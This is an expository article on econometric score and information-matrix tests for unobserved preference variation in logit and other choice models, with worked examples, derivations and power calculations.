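# Information-matrix and score tests for neglected heterogeneity in choice models

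## What is neglected heterogeneity, and why test for it before modelling it?

In econometrics, neglected heterogeneity is variation in preference parameters across people that a fitted model leaves out. Analysts of choice data usually estimate one set of parameters for a whole sample, such as one weight on price and one on travel time. If people weigh these things differently, the estimates are a compromise among them and may not describe anyone. Several tests can detect such variation using only the fit of the model with one set of parameters. The best known is the information-matrix test, which Halbert White proposed in 1982 as a general check of a likelihood model, based on an equality that holds whenever the model is correct. Chesher (1984), in *Testing for Neglected Heterogeneity*, derived a test of the hypothesis that the parameters have zero variance across people and found that it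 was the same as White's test.

### Logit and Bradley–Terry models

Suppose a traveller chooses between two train routes, A and B, that differ only in how long they take. Let x be the time that A saves, in units of ten minutes, and let β be the weight the traveller puts on each unit. The utility of A exceeds the utility of B by xβ plus an error term, which stands for everything the analyst does not observe. The traveller takes A when this total is positive. If the error follows the standard logistic distribution, then

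P(A) = Λ(xβ), where Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the logit model. The odds of choosing A are P(A) / (1 − P(A)), and their logarithm is xβ. With β = 1, a ten-minute saving gives A a probability of 73%, and a thirty-minute saving gives it 95%. When the routes also differ in cost or in the number of changes, x and β become vectors and x′β replaces xβ. With more than two options, the probability of option j is e^(x_j′β) divided by the sum of that expression over all options.

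*Dichotomous or binary responses*, a textbook chapter from Stata Press, uses as its worked example whether married women in Canada had jobs in 1977. A child at home lowers the estimated log-odds of working by 1.58, which divides the odds by about five. The model applies this same estimate to all 263 women in the sample.

The Bradley–Terry model is the logit model for pairs. Each item has a score r, and A beats B with probability Λ(r_A − r_B). If the scores are linear in the items' features, with r_A = x_A′β and r_B = x_B′β, this is the logit model above with x = x_A − x_B.

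### Likelihood, score and Hessian

Now take 200 travellers who each make one choice. Route A saves the first hundred ten minutes, and 69 of them take it. It saves the other hundred thirty minutes, and 75 take it. Write y_i = 1 if traveller i takes A and y_i = 0 otherwise, and let p_i = Λ(x_i β). The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choices people actually made:

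ℓ(β) = Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ].

Its derivative with respect to β is the score, which for the logit model is Σ x_i (y_i − p_i). Each traveller contributes x times a residual, the observed choice minus its fitted probability. At β = 0 every p_i is one half, so the score is 1 × (69 − 50) + 3 × (75 − 50) = 94. A positive score means a larger β would fit better. The score is zero at the maximum-likelihood estimate of β, here about 0.42.

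The second derivative, or Hessian, measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. It equals −Σ p_i (1 − p_i) x_i² (with several attributes, it is a matrix with x_i x_i′ in place of x_i²). At the estimate it is about −179, which gives a standard error of 1/√179, or 0.075. The Hessian is negative at every β, so the log-likelihood has only one peak, and any reliable optimization routine will find it.

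### The two hypotheses

The null hypothesis is that everyone has the same β. Under the alternative, β varies from person to person around a mean b with variance matrix V, and the null is the special case V = 0. Since nobody observes an individual's β, the likelihood of that individual's choices under the alternative is an average over the values β might take:

L_i(b, V) = ∫ P(y_i | x_i, β) g(β; b, V) dβ.

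Here g is the mixing density, the distribution of β across people. If someone makes several choices, the probability inside the integral is the product of the probabilities of each choice, because the person's β is the same for all of them. If β takes only a few values, the integral becomes a weighted sum over types, and the model is called a latent class model. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions mixed logit models can approximate any model of utility-maximising choice as closely as one likes.

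A test of V = 0 has a size, the probability of rejecting the null when it is true, and a power, the probability of rejecting the null when it is false. McFadden and Train measured both for their own test, using simulated samples of 1,000 choices among three options. With a nominal size of 5%, the test rejected in 5.0% of samples from a population without variation. When they gave one coefficient the value 1.5 for half the population and −0.5 for the other half, the test rejected in only 8.2% of samples. Power rose to 39.8% in a second design, where half the people cared only about one attribute and the other half only about another. A failure to reject may therefore mean either that people are alike or that the test had little power to detect their differences.

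AI developers fit a reward model to human comparisons in order to score a system's outputs. When they pool comparisons from many annotators, they also estimate one set of parameters for all of them. The null hypothesis is that all the annotators share one reward function.

### What goes wrong when the variation is left out

Chesher notes that neglected heterogeneity can make estimators inconsistent or inefficient and predictions misleading. An inconsistent estimator converges to the wrong value as the sample grows, while an inefficient one still reaches the right value but has more sampling error than necessary.

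The 200 travellers are an example of the first of these. To the nearest whole number, their choices match those expected from a population in which half the people do not care about time (β = 0) and the other half care a good deal (β = 2), so the mean of β is 1. The table gives the percentage who take route A.

| Time saved by A | People with β = 0 | People with β = 2 | Whole population | Logit at the mean, β = 1 | Single fit, β = 0.42 |
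|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 | 88 | 69 | 73 | 60 |
| 30 minutes | 50 | over 99 | 75 | 95 | 78 |
| 60 minutes | 50 | over 99 | 75 | over 99 | 93 |

Surveying more travellers would not correct the estimate, which stays near 0.42, less than half the mean, if the same two savings are offered in equal numbers. The estimate also depends on which savings the survey offers. It would have been 0.80 if every traveller had faced the ten-minute saving, and 0.37 if they had all faced the thirty-minute saving. The fitted model predicts badly outside the data, giving 93% for a route that saves an hour when the true figure is 75%.

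The population responds to x less steeply than its average member would. The people with β = 2 are almost certain to take A once it saves half an hour, so a further saving cannot move them, and the others were never going to move. For small variation in a single coefficient, a second-order expansion around the mean gives the general form:

average P(A) ≈ Λ(xb) + ½ x² V Λ″(xb), where Λ″ = Λ(1 − Λ)(1 − 2Λ).

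The correction is negative when Λ is above one half and positive when it is below, so averaging over people pulls the probability towards one half. The magnitude of the correction also grows with x², other things equal.

Variation in the constant term has a related effect. Suppose that everyone has β = 1, but an unrecorded attribute of A, such as its scenery, adds 2 to its utility for half the travellers and subtracts 2 for the other half. A saving of ten minutes then raises A's share from 50% to 61%, which a logit model without the scenery matches with a coefficient of only 0.45. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* shows more generally that leaving out a relevant variable pushes the remaining logit coefficients towards zero, even if the omitted variable is uncorrelated with those that remain. For this reason *Logistic regression*, an article for sociologists,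 warns against reading odds ratios as substantive effects or comparing them across models.

Neglected heterogeneity may have little effect on an estimated average, so how much it matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the scenery example, the rise of eleven percentage points is the correct average effect of the time saving, although the coefficient is less than half its true size. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* reports a similar result from its simulations, where the coefficient shrank but the estimated effect on the outcome did not. McFadden and Train found that the plain logit coefficients stayed close to their expected values in both of their simulated populations.

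Neglecting heterogeneity is more worrying when predicting what happens after the set of options changes. A logit model with one coefficient vector implies that a new option takes share from all the existing ones in proportion. Keane and Wasi (2016), in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*, give the example of a new small economy car from Toyota, which in such a model takes the same fraction of buyers from luxury cars as from other small cars. Suppose train routes A and B each have half the passengers, and the operator adds an exact copy of A. A single logit predicts a third for each route, so B falls from 50% to 33%. But if half the passengers choose A over B with odds of nine to one and the other half choose B over A with the same odds, B falls only to about 44%.

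In other models, neglecting heterogeneity only makes the estimates less precise. Hahn, Moon and Shi (2022), in *Test of Neglected Heterogeneity in Dyadic Models*, study outcomes that belong to pairs of agents. They write that ignoring individual effects generally makes maximum likelihood inconsistent, but that in some of these models the estimates remain consistent and converge more slowly. They add that allowing for individual effects that do not exist makes the reported standard errors too large.

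### The case for testing first

One could skip the test, fit the mixture at once and check whether the estimate of V is near zero, but this takes many decisions and a lot of computing.

The researcher has to choose g. Keane and Wasi compared three leading forms on three datasets: a normal distribution, a normal distribution with a random scale, and a mixture of several normals. The best form differed between datasets. They note that a mixture of two or three normals can usually approximate even a complicated distribution well, but it adds many parameters, and choosing the number of components takes judgement.

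Another obstacle is that the integral usually has no closed form. Analysts approximate it by drawing values of β at random and averaging the choice probabilities over the draws, which adds noise. McFadden and Train examined a mixture fitted to 4,654 Californians' choices among vehicles with different fuels, and found that one common formula still understated the standard errors by 10–20% with 250 draws per observation.

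The usual alternative for latent classes is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess at each type's β and population share, and computes the probability that each person belongs to each type. It then re-estimates every type's β with those probabilities as weights, updates the shares, and repeats both steps until the likelihood stops improving. *hyreg2* (2026), which describes a software package for such models, warns that the algorithm can stop at a local maximum and advises several runs from different starting values. It also warns of estimation problems if a class ends up with only a few observations.

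Local maxima are a risk with any method, because the likelihood of a mixture model is not guaranteed to have a single peak. Hole and Yoo (2017), in *The use of heuristic optimization algorithms to facilitate maximum simulated likelihood estimation*, call the choice of starting values crucial for logit models with random parameters. Hess, Bunch and Daly (2025), in *Get me out of this hole*, show how easy it is to miss the problem. They fitted a two-class model to data from a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two public transport routes. The model passed the standard checks, in that the Hessian indicated a proper maximum and the coefficients had sensible signs. They then moved one parameter at a time away from its estimate, held it there and re-estimated the others. Of 450 such refits, 99 had a higher likelihood than the supposed maximum. When they released the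 constraints, these 99 led to four distinct solutions, all better than the original and all apparently sound. The common remedy is to run the estimation from many random starting values, but Hess and colleagues point out that no known method is guaranteed to find the highest peak.

A score test avoids most of this work. At V = 0 the mixture is the ordinary logit model, so the analyst takes the logit estimate of β and computes the slope of the mixture's log-likelihood as V moves away from zero. If the slope is positive and larger than chance would explain, some variation in β would improve the fit, and the test rejects the null. The analyst doesn't need to simulate an integral or fit a second model. The analyst also doesn't need to choose g, because the form of Chesher's test does not depend on the distribution of the varying parameters. Hahn, Newey and Smith (2011) also note in *Tests for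 Neglected Heterogeneity in Moment Condition Models* that parameter variation can be difficult to control for in practice but is often fairly straightforward to test for.

The approach is still in use. *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* (2026) presents a score test for product attributes omitted from a demand model, including attributes whose coefficients vary across consumers. The test is computed from the restricted estimates alone.

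However, if an analyst keeps the single-parameter model when the test does not reject it and fits a mixture when it does, the final estimates depend on the test result, and the usual standard errors do not account for this. Hahn, Moon and Shi raise this problem, known as pre-test bias, for their own test and say they have no general solution. It is most troublesome when the variation is large enough to distort the estimates but small enough that the test often misses it.

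## Why does random variation in parameters show up in the information matrix?

Chesher derived his test by letting the parameters vary across people. It coincides with White's test, which requires no assumption that people differ. White's test is based on an identity that follows from probabilities adding up to one.

### The information-matrix equality

Let f(y; β) be the probability (or density, if y is continuous) that the model assigns to outcome y when the parameters are β. Let ∇ and ∇² denote the vector of first derivatives and the matrix of second derivatives with respect to β. One observation's score is s = ∇log f, and its Hessian is H = ∇²log f.

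Whatever the value of β, the density integrates to one:

∫ f(y; β) dy = 1.

The right-hand side does not change with β, so every derivative of the left-hand side must be zero. The first derivative is ∫ ∇f dy. Since ∇f = s f, this integral is the expected score, so E[s] = 0 at the true parameters. The second derivative gives ∫ ∇²f dy = 0, or equivalently

E[∇²f / f] = 0.

Differentiating log f twice gives H = ∇²f / f − s s′, so ∇²f / f = H + s s′. Substituting this into the line above yields the information-matrix equality:

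E[s s′] = −E[H].

The left side is the variance of the score, and the right side is the average curvature of the log-likelihood. Both equal the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data can determine β.

The proof takes derivatives inside the integral, which is valid for the usual choice models but not for models where β sets the range of possible outcomes, such as a uniform distribution between 0 and β. It also takes the expectation over the same f that appears inside the derivatives. If the data come from another distribution, f no longer cancels, and the two sides generally differ.

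### White's test

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, turned the equality into a test. The analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood, computes H + s s′ for each observation at the estimate, and averages over the sample. If the model is correct, every element of this average matrix tends to zero as the sample grows. The simpler identity E[s] = 0 cannot serve as a test, because the average score is zero at the estimate whether or not the model is correct. For the 200 travellers of the previous section, the squared scores sum to about 192 and the negative Hessians sum to 179.

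The matrix is symmetric, so a model with k parameters gives k(k + 1)/2 distinct elements: 3 for two parameters and 55 for ten. Stack them in a vector d, with sample average d̄. White's statistic is

n d̄′ W⁻¹ d̄,

where n is the sample size and W estimates the variance matrix of √n d̄. Bera and Lee (1989), in *Information Matrix Test, Parameter Heterogeneity and ARCH*, write out W and show that it must allow for the estimation of β. In a correct model, the adjustment amounts to removing from each observation's d the part that a regression on its score would predict. The statistic then follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each element of d.

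A rejection also affects the standard errors. In a correct model, the analyst can obtain them by inverting either estimate of the information matrix. Golden, Henley, White and colleagues (2013) point out in *New Directions in Information Matrix Testing* that both sets of standard errors are inconsistent when the equality fails. They recommend the robust "sandwich" formula A⁻¹BA⁻¹, where A is the average of −H and B is the average of s s′. This corrects the standard errors but not the estimate, so a travel-time coefficient estimated at 0.42 in a population whose mean is 1 would remain 0.42.

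White's test does not require the analyst to specify an alternative model, and a rejection by the full test does not identify the fault. The analyst can instead test selected elements of d̄. Golden and colleagues report that White recommended such directional tests in 1982 but that most later research examined only the full version. Their generalisation allows any smooth function of A and B that equals zero when the matrices are equal. One example compares the determinants of the two implied covariance matrices and has one degree of freedom regardless of the number of parameters.

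### Chesher's derivation

Now suppose that a person's parameters are β = b + η, where b is the population mean and η is that person's deviation from it, with mean zero and variance matrix V. For a small deviation, a second-order Taylor expansion around b gives

f(y; b + η) ≈ f + η′∇f + ½ η′∇²f η,

with f and its derivatives on the right evaluated at b. The mixture density is the average of this over people. The linear term drops out because η averages zero. The average of η′∇²f η is tr(V∇²f), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal elements. Hence

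mixture density ≈ f + ½ tr(V∇²f).

Dividing the correction by f and using log(1 + z) ≈ z for small z gives the log-likelihood of one observation:

log f + ½ tr(V ∇²f / f).

Its derivative with respect to V, at V = 0, is

½ ∇²f / f = ½ (H + s s′).

Apart from the factor ½, this is the matrix that White's test averages. For a covariance the factor is 1, because each covariance appears twice in V, but these constants cancel when the statistic is divided by its standard error. The score test and White's test both evaluate the matrix at the single-parameter estimate, so they coincide.

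With one parameter, averaging over values of β on either side of b raises the probability of an outcome y if f(y; β) curves upwards in β around b (∇²f > 0), and lowers it if f curves downwards. When everyone has the same β, E[∇²f / f] = 0. When β varies, outcomes whose probability rises under averaging occur more often than a model with a common β predicts, so the average of ∇²f / f becomes positive.

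With several parameters, each diagonal element of H + s s′ corresponds to the variance of one coefficient and each off-diagonal element to a covariance. If only the price coefficient may vary, an analyst can test the diagonal element for price. If all the coefficients may vary, independently and with the same variance, the analyst can test the sum of the diagonal. The full test leaves V unrestricted.

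White's statistic is a quadratic form, so it also grows when s s′ is too small relative to −H. Variation in parameters cannot produce that pattern near V = 0, because variances are never negative. Gu (2014), in *Neyman's C(α) Test for Unobserved Heterogeneity*, gains power by building this restriction into the decision rule.

### Why the shape of the distribution drops out

The derivation used only the mean and variance of η. To see what happened to the rest of its distribution, take a single parameter and write η = √v · w, where v is the variance and w has mean zero, variance one and whatever shape the population has. Continuing the expansion gives

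mixture density = f + (v/2) f″ + (v^(3/2)/6) E[w³] f‴ + (v²/24) E[w⁴] f⁗ + …,

where primes denote derivatives with respect to β. Skewness enters through E[w³] and the weight of the tails through E[w⁴], but both are multiplied by powers of v greater than one. Their contribution to the slope at v = 0 is therefore zero. Whether β takes two values or follows a bell curve, the slope is ½ f″/f.

This calculation treats the variance v as the parameter because the slope with respect to the standard deviation √v is always zero at the null. Hahn, Newey and Smith present Chesher's argument for a symmetric mixing distribution, where the slope with respect to v takes the form 0/0 and L'Hôpital's rule gives its value. Symmetry makes E[w³] = 0, which removes a term in v^(3/2). That term lies between v and v² in order, so it would disturb the quadratic approximation in v on which standard large-sample theory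 relies. Gu shows that symmetry is unnecessary, using a different approximation argument that gives the same score for skewed distributions too.

The test is also the same whether β or a transformation of it, such as its logarithm, is assumed to vary. If β = h(γ), the second derivative of f with respect to γ, divided by f, is h′² (f″/f) + h″ s. The scores s sum to zero at the maximum-likelihood estimate, so summing over observations leaves only the first term, which is a multiple of the original quantity. Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana (2024), in *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, note that the information-matrix test is numerically invariant to such reparameterizations.

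Gu regards this independence from the mixing distribution as both a merit and a drawback. The same statistic has power against a large class of populations, but a rejection does not show which one the data came from. An analyst who then fits a mixture must still choose between types and a continuous distribution. The shape of the mixing distribution also affects power when the variation is large, because the terms in v^(3/2) and v² are no longer negligible.

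### The normal case

Suppose that each person supplies one measurement y, which has a normal distribution with variance 1 around that person's mean. The null hypothesis is that everyone has the same mean μ. The score is y − μ and the Hessian is −1, so

H + s² = (y − μ)² − 1.

The test therefore compares the average squared deviation from the sample mean with 1. If individual means have variance 0.25, the expected squared deviation is 1.25, while minus the Hessian is still 1. In a sample of 200, the average squared deviation has a standard error of √(2/200) = 0.1 under the null, so a gap of 0.25 is 2.5 standard errors.

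We can check Chesher's expansion here against two exact results. If the individual means are normal with variance v, then y is normal with variance 1 + v, and the derivative of its log-density at v = 0 is ½[(y − μ)² − 1]. If instead half the population has a mean √v above μ and the other half √v below, the density of y is the original normal density multiplied by e^(−v/2) cosh(√v (y − μ)), and its logarithm has the same derivative at v = 0. Averaging over people spreads the density outwards, so observations far from μ favour the mixture. An observation two units from μ contributes +1.5 to the score for v, and one exactly at μ contributes −0.5.

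The test works only because the analyst knows that the variance around each person's mean is 1. If the analyst had to estimate it, the estimate would come out near 1.25 and the gap would be zero. This is because the second derivative of the density with respect to μ is proportional to its first derivative with respect to the variance, and maximum likelihood sets the sum of the latter to zero. If the individual means were normal, no other test could distinguish variation in the means from a larger noise variance, because normal means plus normal noise give a normal distribution with a larger variance. Gu excludes such cases by assumption. Hahn, Newey and Smith warn of similar redundancies in models built on the normal distribution, including linear regression and probit, the normal-error counterpart of logit.

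### Earlier tests for counts and regressions

Statisticians had studied special cases well before White and Chesher. Gu traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott, who in 1966 tested whether the rate in a Poisson model varies from one unit to another. The Poisson distribution describes counts, such as the number of accidents each driver has in a year, and its variance equals its mean λ. For this model

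H + s² = [(y − λ)² − y] / λ²,

which averages zero when the sample variance equals the sample mean. If drivers have an average of two accidents and their individual rates vary with variance 0.5, the variance of the counts rises to 2.5. Statisticians call this excess overdispersion. Neyman and Scott used Neyman's C(α) method, which *Sample-Size Calculation for Tests of Homogeneity* (2016) still recommends for its convenience and its simple limiting distribution.

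David Cox put the argument in general form in 1983. He considered a parameter whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, which keeps the overdispersion on the borderline of what a test can detect. He showed that the mixture density then equals f × (1 + c), where the correction c is proportional to H + s². He proposed a test that sums this correction over the sample, and Bera and Lee describe that test as essentially the information-matrix test.

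For counts, the analyst can also test without fully specifying the alternative model. Cameron and Trivedi (1990), in *Regression-Based Tests for Overdispersion in the Poisson Models*, specify only how the variance might depend on the mean. Their best test is the t-test from an auxiliary regression.

In linear regression, the same reasoning leads to a test that White had published in 1980. Let y = x′β + ε, where ε has variance σ². If β varies across people with variance matrix V, independently of ε, then

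Var(y | x) = σ² + x′Vx.

The spread of the residuals now depends on x, a condition called heteroskedasticity. White's 1980 test regresses the squared residuals on the squares and cross-products of the elements of x, which are the terms in x′Vx. Suppose σ² = 1, a single coefficient has variance 0.25, and half the sample has x = 1 and the other half x = 3. The residual variance is 1.25 in the first half and 3.25 in the second. A regression that assumes a common variance estimates it at about 2.25, which is too high for x = 1 and too low for x = 3. If everyone had x = 1, the variation in the coefficient would be undetectable, as in the normal example with an unknown variance.

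Hall (1987), in *The Information Matrix Test for the Linear Model*, applied the 1982 test to a regression with normal errors and found that the statistic splits in large samples into three independent parts. One is White's 1980 test, and the others use the third and fourth powers of the residuals. Chesher's argument explains why these powers appear, because σ² is also a parameter and may vary across people. If it does, the pooled residuals have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which raises their average fourth power. If σ² and β vary together, the residuals become skewed in a way that depends on x, and the part that uses third powers detects this.

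Hall also found that the combined test is never the most powerful one against heteroskedasticity, skewness or heavy tails, and that it fails to detect serial correlation, in which each error depends on the one before. Bera and Lee explain that the test misses serial correlation with a fixed coefficient because such correlation changes the expected value of an error given its predecessor, and this change cannot be expressed as variation in a parameter.

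Bera and Lee also considered serial correlation whose strength varies over time. They let each error equal φ times the previous error plus new noise with variance σ², and added φ to the model's parameters. If φ varies around zero with variance α, the variance of the current error is σ² + α times the square of the previous one. This is the variance in the ARCH model (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which Robert Engle proposed in 1982 for series whose volatility comes in bursts. The component of White's test that corresponds to the variance of φ reduces to Engle's test for ARCH, so the same formula gives tests for both varying tastes and changing volatility. Amengual and colleagues found that the test for multinomial logit models also resembles White's 1980 test, with the difference between chosen and predicted options in place of the regression residual.

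### Higher derivatives and the Bartlett identities

Differentiating ∫ f dy = 1 twice gives the information-matrix equality. A third derivative gives E[f‴/f] = 0, a fourth gives E[f⁗/f] = 0, and so on; these are the Bartlett identities. Chesher, Scaillet and colleagues developed a test that can use any chosen subset of them in *Bartlett Identities Tests* (1999), and interpreted it as a score test for neglected heterogeneity.

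The higher identities contain information about the shape of the mixing distribution that White's test does not use. In the normal model with variance 1, where e = y − μ, dividing the second, third and fourth derivatives of the density by the density gives e² − 1, e³ − 3e and e⁴ − 6e² + 3. If individual means vary around μ, the expected values of these expressions are the second, third and fourth moments of that variation. The table gives these moments for three populations whose individual means have the same variance.

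| Distribution of individual means around μ | e² − 1 | e³ − 3e | e⁴ − 6e² + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −0.5, half at +0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Normal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Four fifths at −0.25, one fifth at +1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| *Standard error of the average, 200 people, no variation* | *0.10* | *0.17* | *0.35* |

White's test uses only the column for e² − 1, where the populations are identical. The third derivative distinguishes the skewed population from the others, and the fourth separates the two symmetric ones. But sampling error grows quickly with the order of the derivative. With 200 people, the variance of the individual means is 2.5 standard errors from zero, while the skewness in the last population is only about one standard error from zero. Learning the shape of the variation therefore requires a much larger sample than detecting it.

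Chesher and colleagues also show that the full set of identities is often complete, meaning that all of them hold if and only if the model is correct. They prove this for normal, exponential and Poisson models. White's test checks only the information-matrix equality, which a wrong model can satisfy while violating a later identity. In a finite sample, though, an analyst can test only some of the identities, and the result again depends on which ones.

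### Models without a density

Most of the tests so far require a complete probability model. Economists often prefer to assume only that certain functions of the data and the parameters average to zero at the true β. For example, if a person's expected spending is exp(xβ), the residual y − exp(xβ) should average zero, and so should its products with x and x². The generalised method of moments (GMM) chooses the β that brings the sample averages of such functions, called moment conditions, as close to zero as possible. Because these assumptions don't specify a density, we can't compute the average of H + s s′.

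Parameter variation still changes these averages. If each person has their own β = b + η, average spending at a given x is exp(xb) multiplied by the average of exp(xη), which is about 1 + ½x²v when the variance v of η is small. Average spending therefore exceeds exp(xb) by a proportion that grows with x², and changing the single coefficient cannot reproduce this excess if x takes several values. The excess is about ½x²v exp(xb), which is half the variance times the second derivative of exp(xβ) with respect to β, evaluated at b. The correction in Chesher's expansion has the same form, with f in place of exp(xβ).

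Hahn, Newey and Smith derive the test from this parallel. They look for the weighted combination of moment conditions that gives the test the greatest power against small variation. When a person's η is unrelated to the first derivatives of the moment conditions, the best weights come from the second derivatives and the usual GMM weighting matrix. They also obtain the same statistic from a GMM analogue of the information-matrix equality.

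Under these weaker assumptions, the number of moment conditions must exceed the number of parameters by at least the number of variances and covariances under test. The second derivatives must also be nonzero, so this version cannot be used if the moment conditions are linear in β.

Hahn, Newey and Smith derive a further version from generalised empirical likelihood (GEL), a family of estimators that reweights the observations until the moment conditions hold exactly. GMM usually computes its weighting matrix from a preliminary estimate of β, whereas GEL lets the matrix change with β. This adds terms involving the covariance between the moment conditions and their first derivatives. These terms allow a person's parameters to be correlated with the derivatives. Such correlation is likely when the parameters help determine the model's explanatory variables, as when last year's spending helps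 predict this year's. In static panel models the extra terms vanish, and the GMM and GEL versions agree.

They also prove that, under regularity conditions, the test will almost surely reject in a large enough sample if the second derivatives are correlated, after weighting, with the average residuals that remain at the single-parameter estimate. If the misfit does not produce this correlation, the theorem does not guarantee rejection, however large the sample.

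## How small a variation can the test detect, and how does it compare with fitting a mixture?

At the null, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the standard deviation of preferences is always zero, so a score test for variation has to use the curvature instead. As a result, small variation is much harder to detect than a small change in an average.

### The vanishing first derivative

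Write a person's parameter as b + σw, where w has mean zero and variance one, and σ is the standard deviation across people. The density of an outcome y is the average of f(y; b + σw) over w. Its derivative with respect to σ, at σ = 0, is

E[w] f′(y; b) = 0.

At σ = 0, the derivative of f with respect to σ is zero for every y. If β rises a little for some people and falls correspondingly for others, the effects on the probability of any outcome cancel to first order. The score for σ is this derivative divided by f, so it is zero in every dataset. The Fisher information about σ is the variance of the score, so it is zero too, and the standard theory of score tests does not apply.

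Take the normal example from the previous section, in which each person supplies one measurement with variance 1 around their own mean. Let e be the measurement's deviation from the population mean. If the individual means are normal, the log-density is, apart from a constant,

−½ log(1 + σ²) − e² / (2(1 + σ²)).

The first derivative of one person's log-likelihood with respect to σ is σ(e² − 1 − σ²)/(1 + σ²)², where e is that person's deviation. This is zero at σ = 0. The second derivative there is e² − 1, the quantity that White's test averages. If 200 people have an average squared deviation of 1.25, their total log-likelihood rises by only 0.24 as σ goes from 0 to 0.1. The rise from σ = 0 is 0.89 at σ = 0.2 and 2.69 at the peak, σ = 0.5.

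Gu uses this second derivative as the score. When its sum over the sample is positive, σ = 0 is a local minimum of the log-likelihood, so some variation improves the fit. When the sum is negative, σ = 0 is a local maximum.

### Allowing for the estimated mean

The second derivative depends on the population mean b, which the analyst has to estimate. An error in that estimate can shift the sum and look like variation. Jerzy Neyman's C(α) method of 1959 removes this effect by projection. Let S_σ be the sum of the second-order scores and S_b the sum of the ordinary scores for b. The method replaces S_σ with

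S_σ − J_σb J_bb⁻¹ S_b,

where J_σb is the covariance between the two scores and J_bb is the variance of the score for b. This is the residual from a regression of one score on the other. Small errors in b no longer affect it in large samples, so the analyst can use any estimator of b whose error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. At the maximum-likelihood estimate S_b is zero and the method reduces to the ordinary score test, but the variance in the denominator must still be that of the residual.

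Projection can remove much of the information about variation across people. Suppose the time y that people take to find a job follows an exponential distribution with rate 1. The score for the rate is 1 − y and the second-order score is y² − 2y, which has variance 8. After projection it becomes y² − 4y + 2, with variance 4, so not knowing the average rate halves the information. A Weibull model adds a shape parameter, which lets the chance of finding a job rise or fall with the time already spent looking. Estimating the shape as well reduces the variance to about 1.6, because variation across people produces data similar to those from a declining chance of success, as those who find jobs quickly leave the pool first. To detect a given small variation, the analyst then needs about five times as many people as if the rate and the shape were known.

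In the normal example, where the noise variance is known, the projection changes nothing, because e and e² − 1 are uncorrelated.

### The n^(−1/4) rate

How many people does the normal example require? If everyone has the same mean, the average of e² − 1 has a standard error of √(2/n), and a one-sided 5% test rejects when the average exceeds 1.645 √(2/n). If the individual means are normal with standard deviation σ, the average is centred on σ² and its standard error grows to (1 + σ²)√(2/n). For 80% power, σ² must lie 0.842 of these larger standard errors above the threshold:

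σ² = [1.645 + 0.842(1 + σ²)] √(2/n).

Solving for n gives

n = 2 [(1.645 + 0.842(1 + σ²)) / σ²]².

With σ = 0.5, the expression in the outer brackets is 2.70/0.25 = 10.8, so the test needs about 230 people. With σ = 0.25, it is 2.54/0.0625 = 40.6, and the test needs about 3,300.

The last column of the table gives the sample needed for an easier problem, in which half the people have a mean that is σ above the average and the other half have a mean that is σ below it. The analyst knows from a recorded trait who is in which half, so comparing the two group averages is enough.

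| Standard deviation of individual means | Sample needed, variation unobserved | Sample needed, groups known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 230 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 3,300 | 100 |
| 0.125 | 51,000 | 400 |

Halving σ quadruples the sample needed when the groups are known, and multiplies it by 14 to 16 when they are not. An analyst who suspects that preferences differ by age or region should therefore test those differences directly, and use the score test for whatever variation remains.

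The expected value of the standardised statistic is σ²√(n/2), so the smallest detectable variance shrinks like n^(−1/2) and the smallest detectable standard deviation like n^(−1/4). Gu proves more generally that if σ = δn^(−1/4) for a fixed δ, the statistic is approximately normal with variance one and mean δ²√J, where J is the variance of ½f″/f after projection. The power then approaches a limit between the size of the test and one as n grows. Gu also shows that no test of the same size has more power against such alternatives in large samples. This optimality is local, and Gu acknowledges that little is known about the power in finite samples or against variation that does not shrink as n grows.

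### Skewed populations

Patrick Moran's 1973 study of these score tests assumed that the third moment of w is zero. According to Gu, Moran remarked that this condition was hard to rationalise. Chesher's symmetry assumption implies the same condition. Gu traces the condition to Moran's and Chesher's use of the variance v = σ² as the parameter, which makes the second derivative of the log-density infinite at v = 0 unless E[w³] = 0.

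If σ is the parameter, this problem does not arise, and the effect of skewness vanishes as the sample grows. For σ of order n^(−1/4), the second-order term in the log-likelihood is (σ²/2) Σ f″/f. The factor σ² shrinks like n^(−1/2) while the sum grows like √n, so the term keeps its size. The third-order term is (σ³/6) E[w³] Σ f‴/f. Its sum also grows only like √n, because f‴/f averages zero under the null, but σ³ shrinks like n^(−3/4), so the term vanishes. The fourth-order part that remains is −(σ⁴/8) Σ (f″/f)², which converges to a constant. The log-likelihood therefore has the quadratic approximation that large-sample theory requires, whether or not w is symmetric.

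In the normal example with σ = 0.25, n = 3,300 and a skewness of 1.5, the standard deviation under the null is 2.5 for the second-order term and 0.55 for the third-order term. If σ halves and n rises sixteenfold, the second-order term's standard deviation stays the same and the third-order term's halves.

Gu's proof also requires fewer derivatives of the density than a direct Taylor expansion, which needs five. Gu adapts Lucien Le Cam's method of approximating the square root of the density on average over outcomes.

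### One-sided tests

Since variances are never negative, the test should reject when the standardised statistic Z exceeds 1.645, and not when it is far below zero. Equivalently, the analyst can set negative values of Z to zero, square the result and reject if it exceeds 2.71. Under the null, Z is negative half the time, so the squared statistic is zero with probability one half and otherwise follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The usual notation for this mixture is ½χ²₀ + ½χ²₁.

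White's test squares Z without setting negative values to zero and uses the critical value 3.84, so it rejects when Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the normal example with σ = 0.5 and 230 people, this lowers the power from 80% to about 72%. Returning to 80% takes about 290 people, a quarter more.

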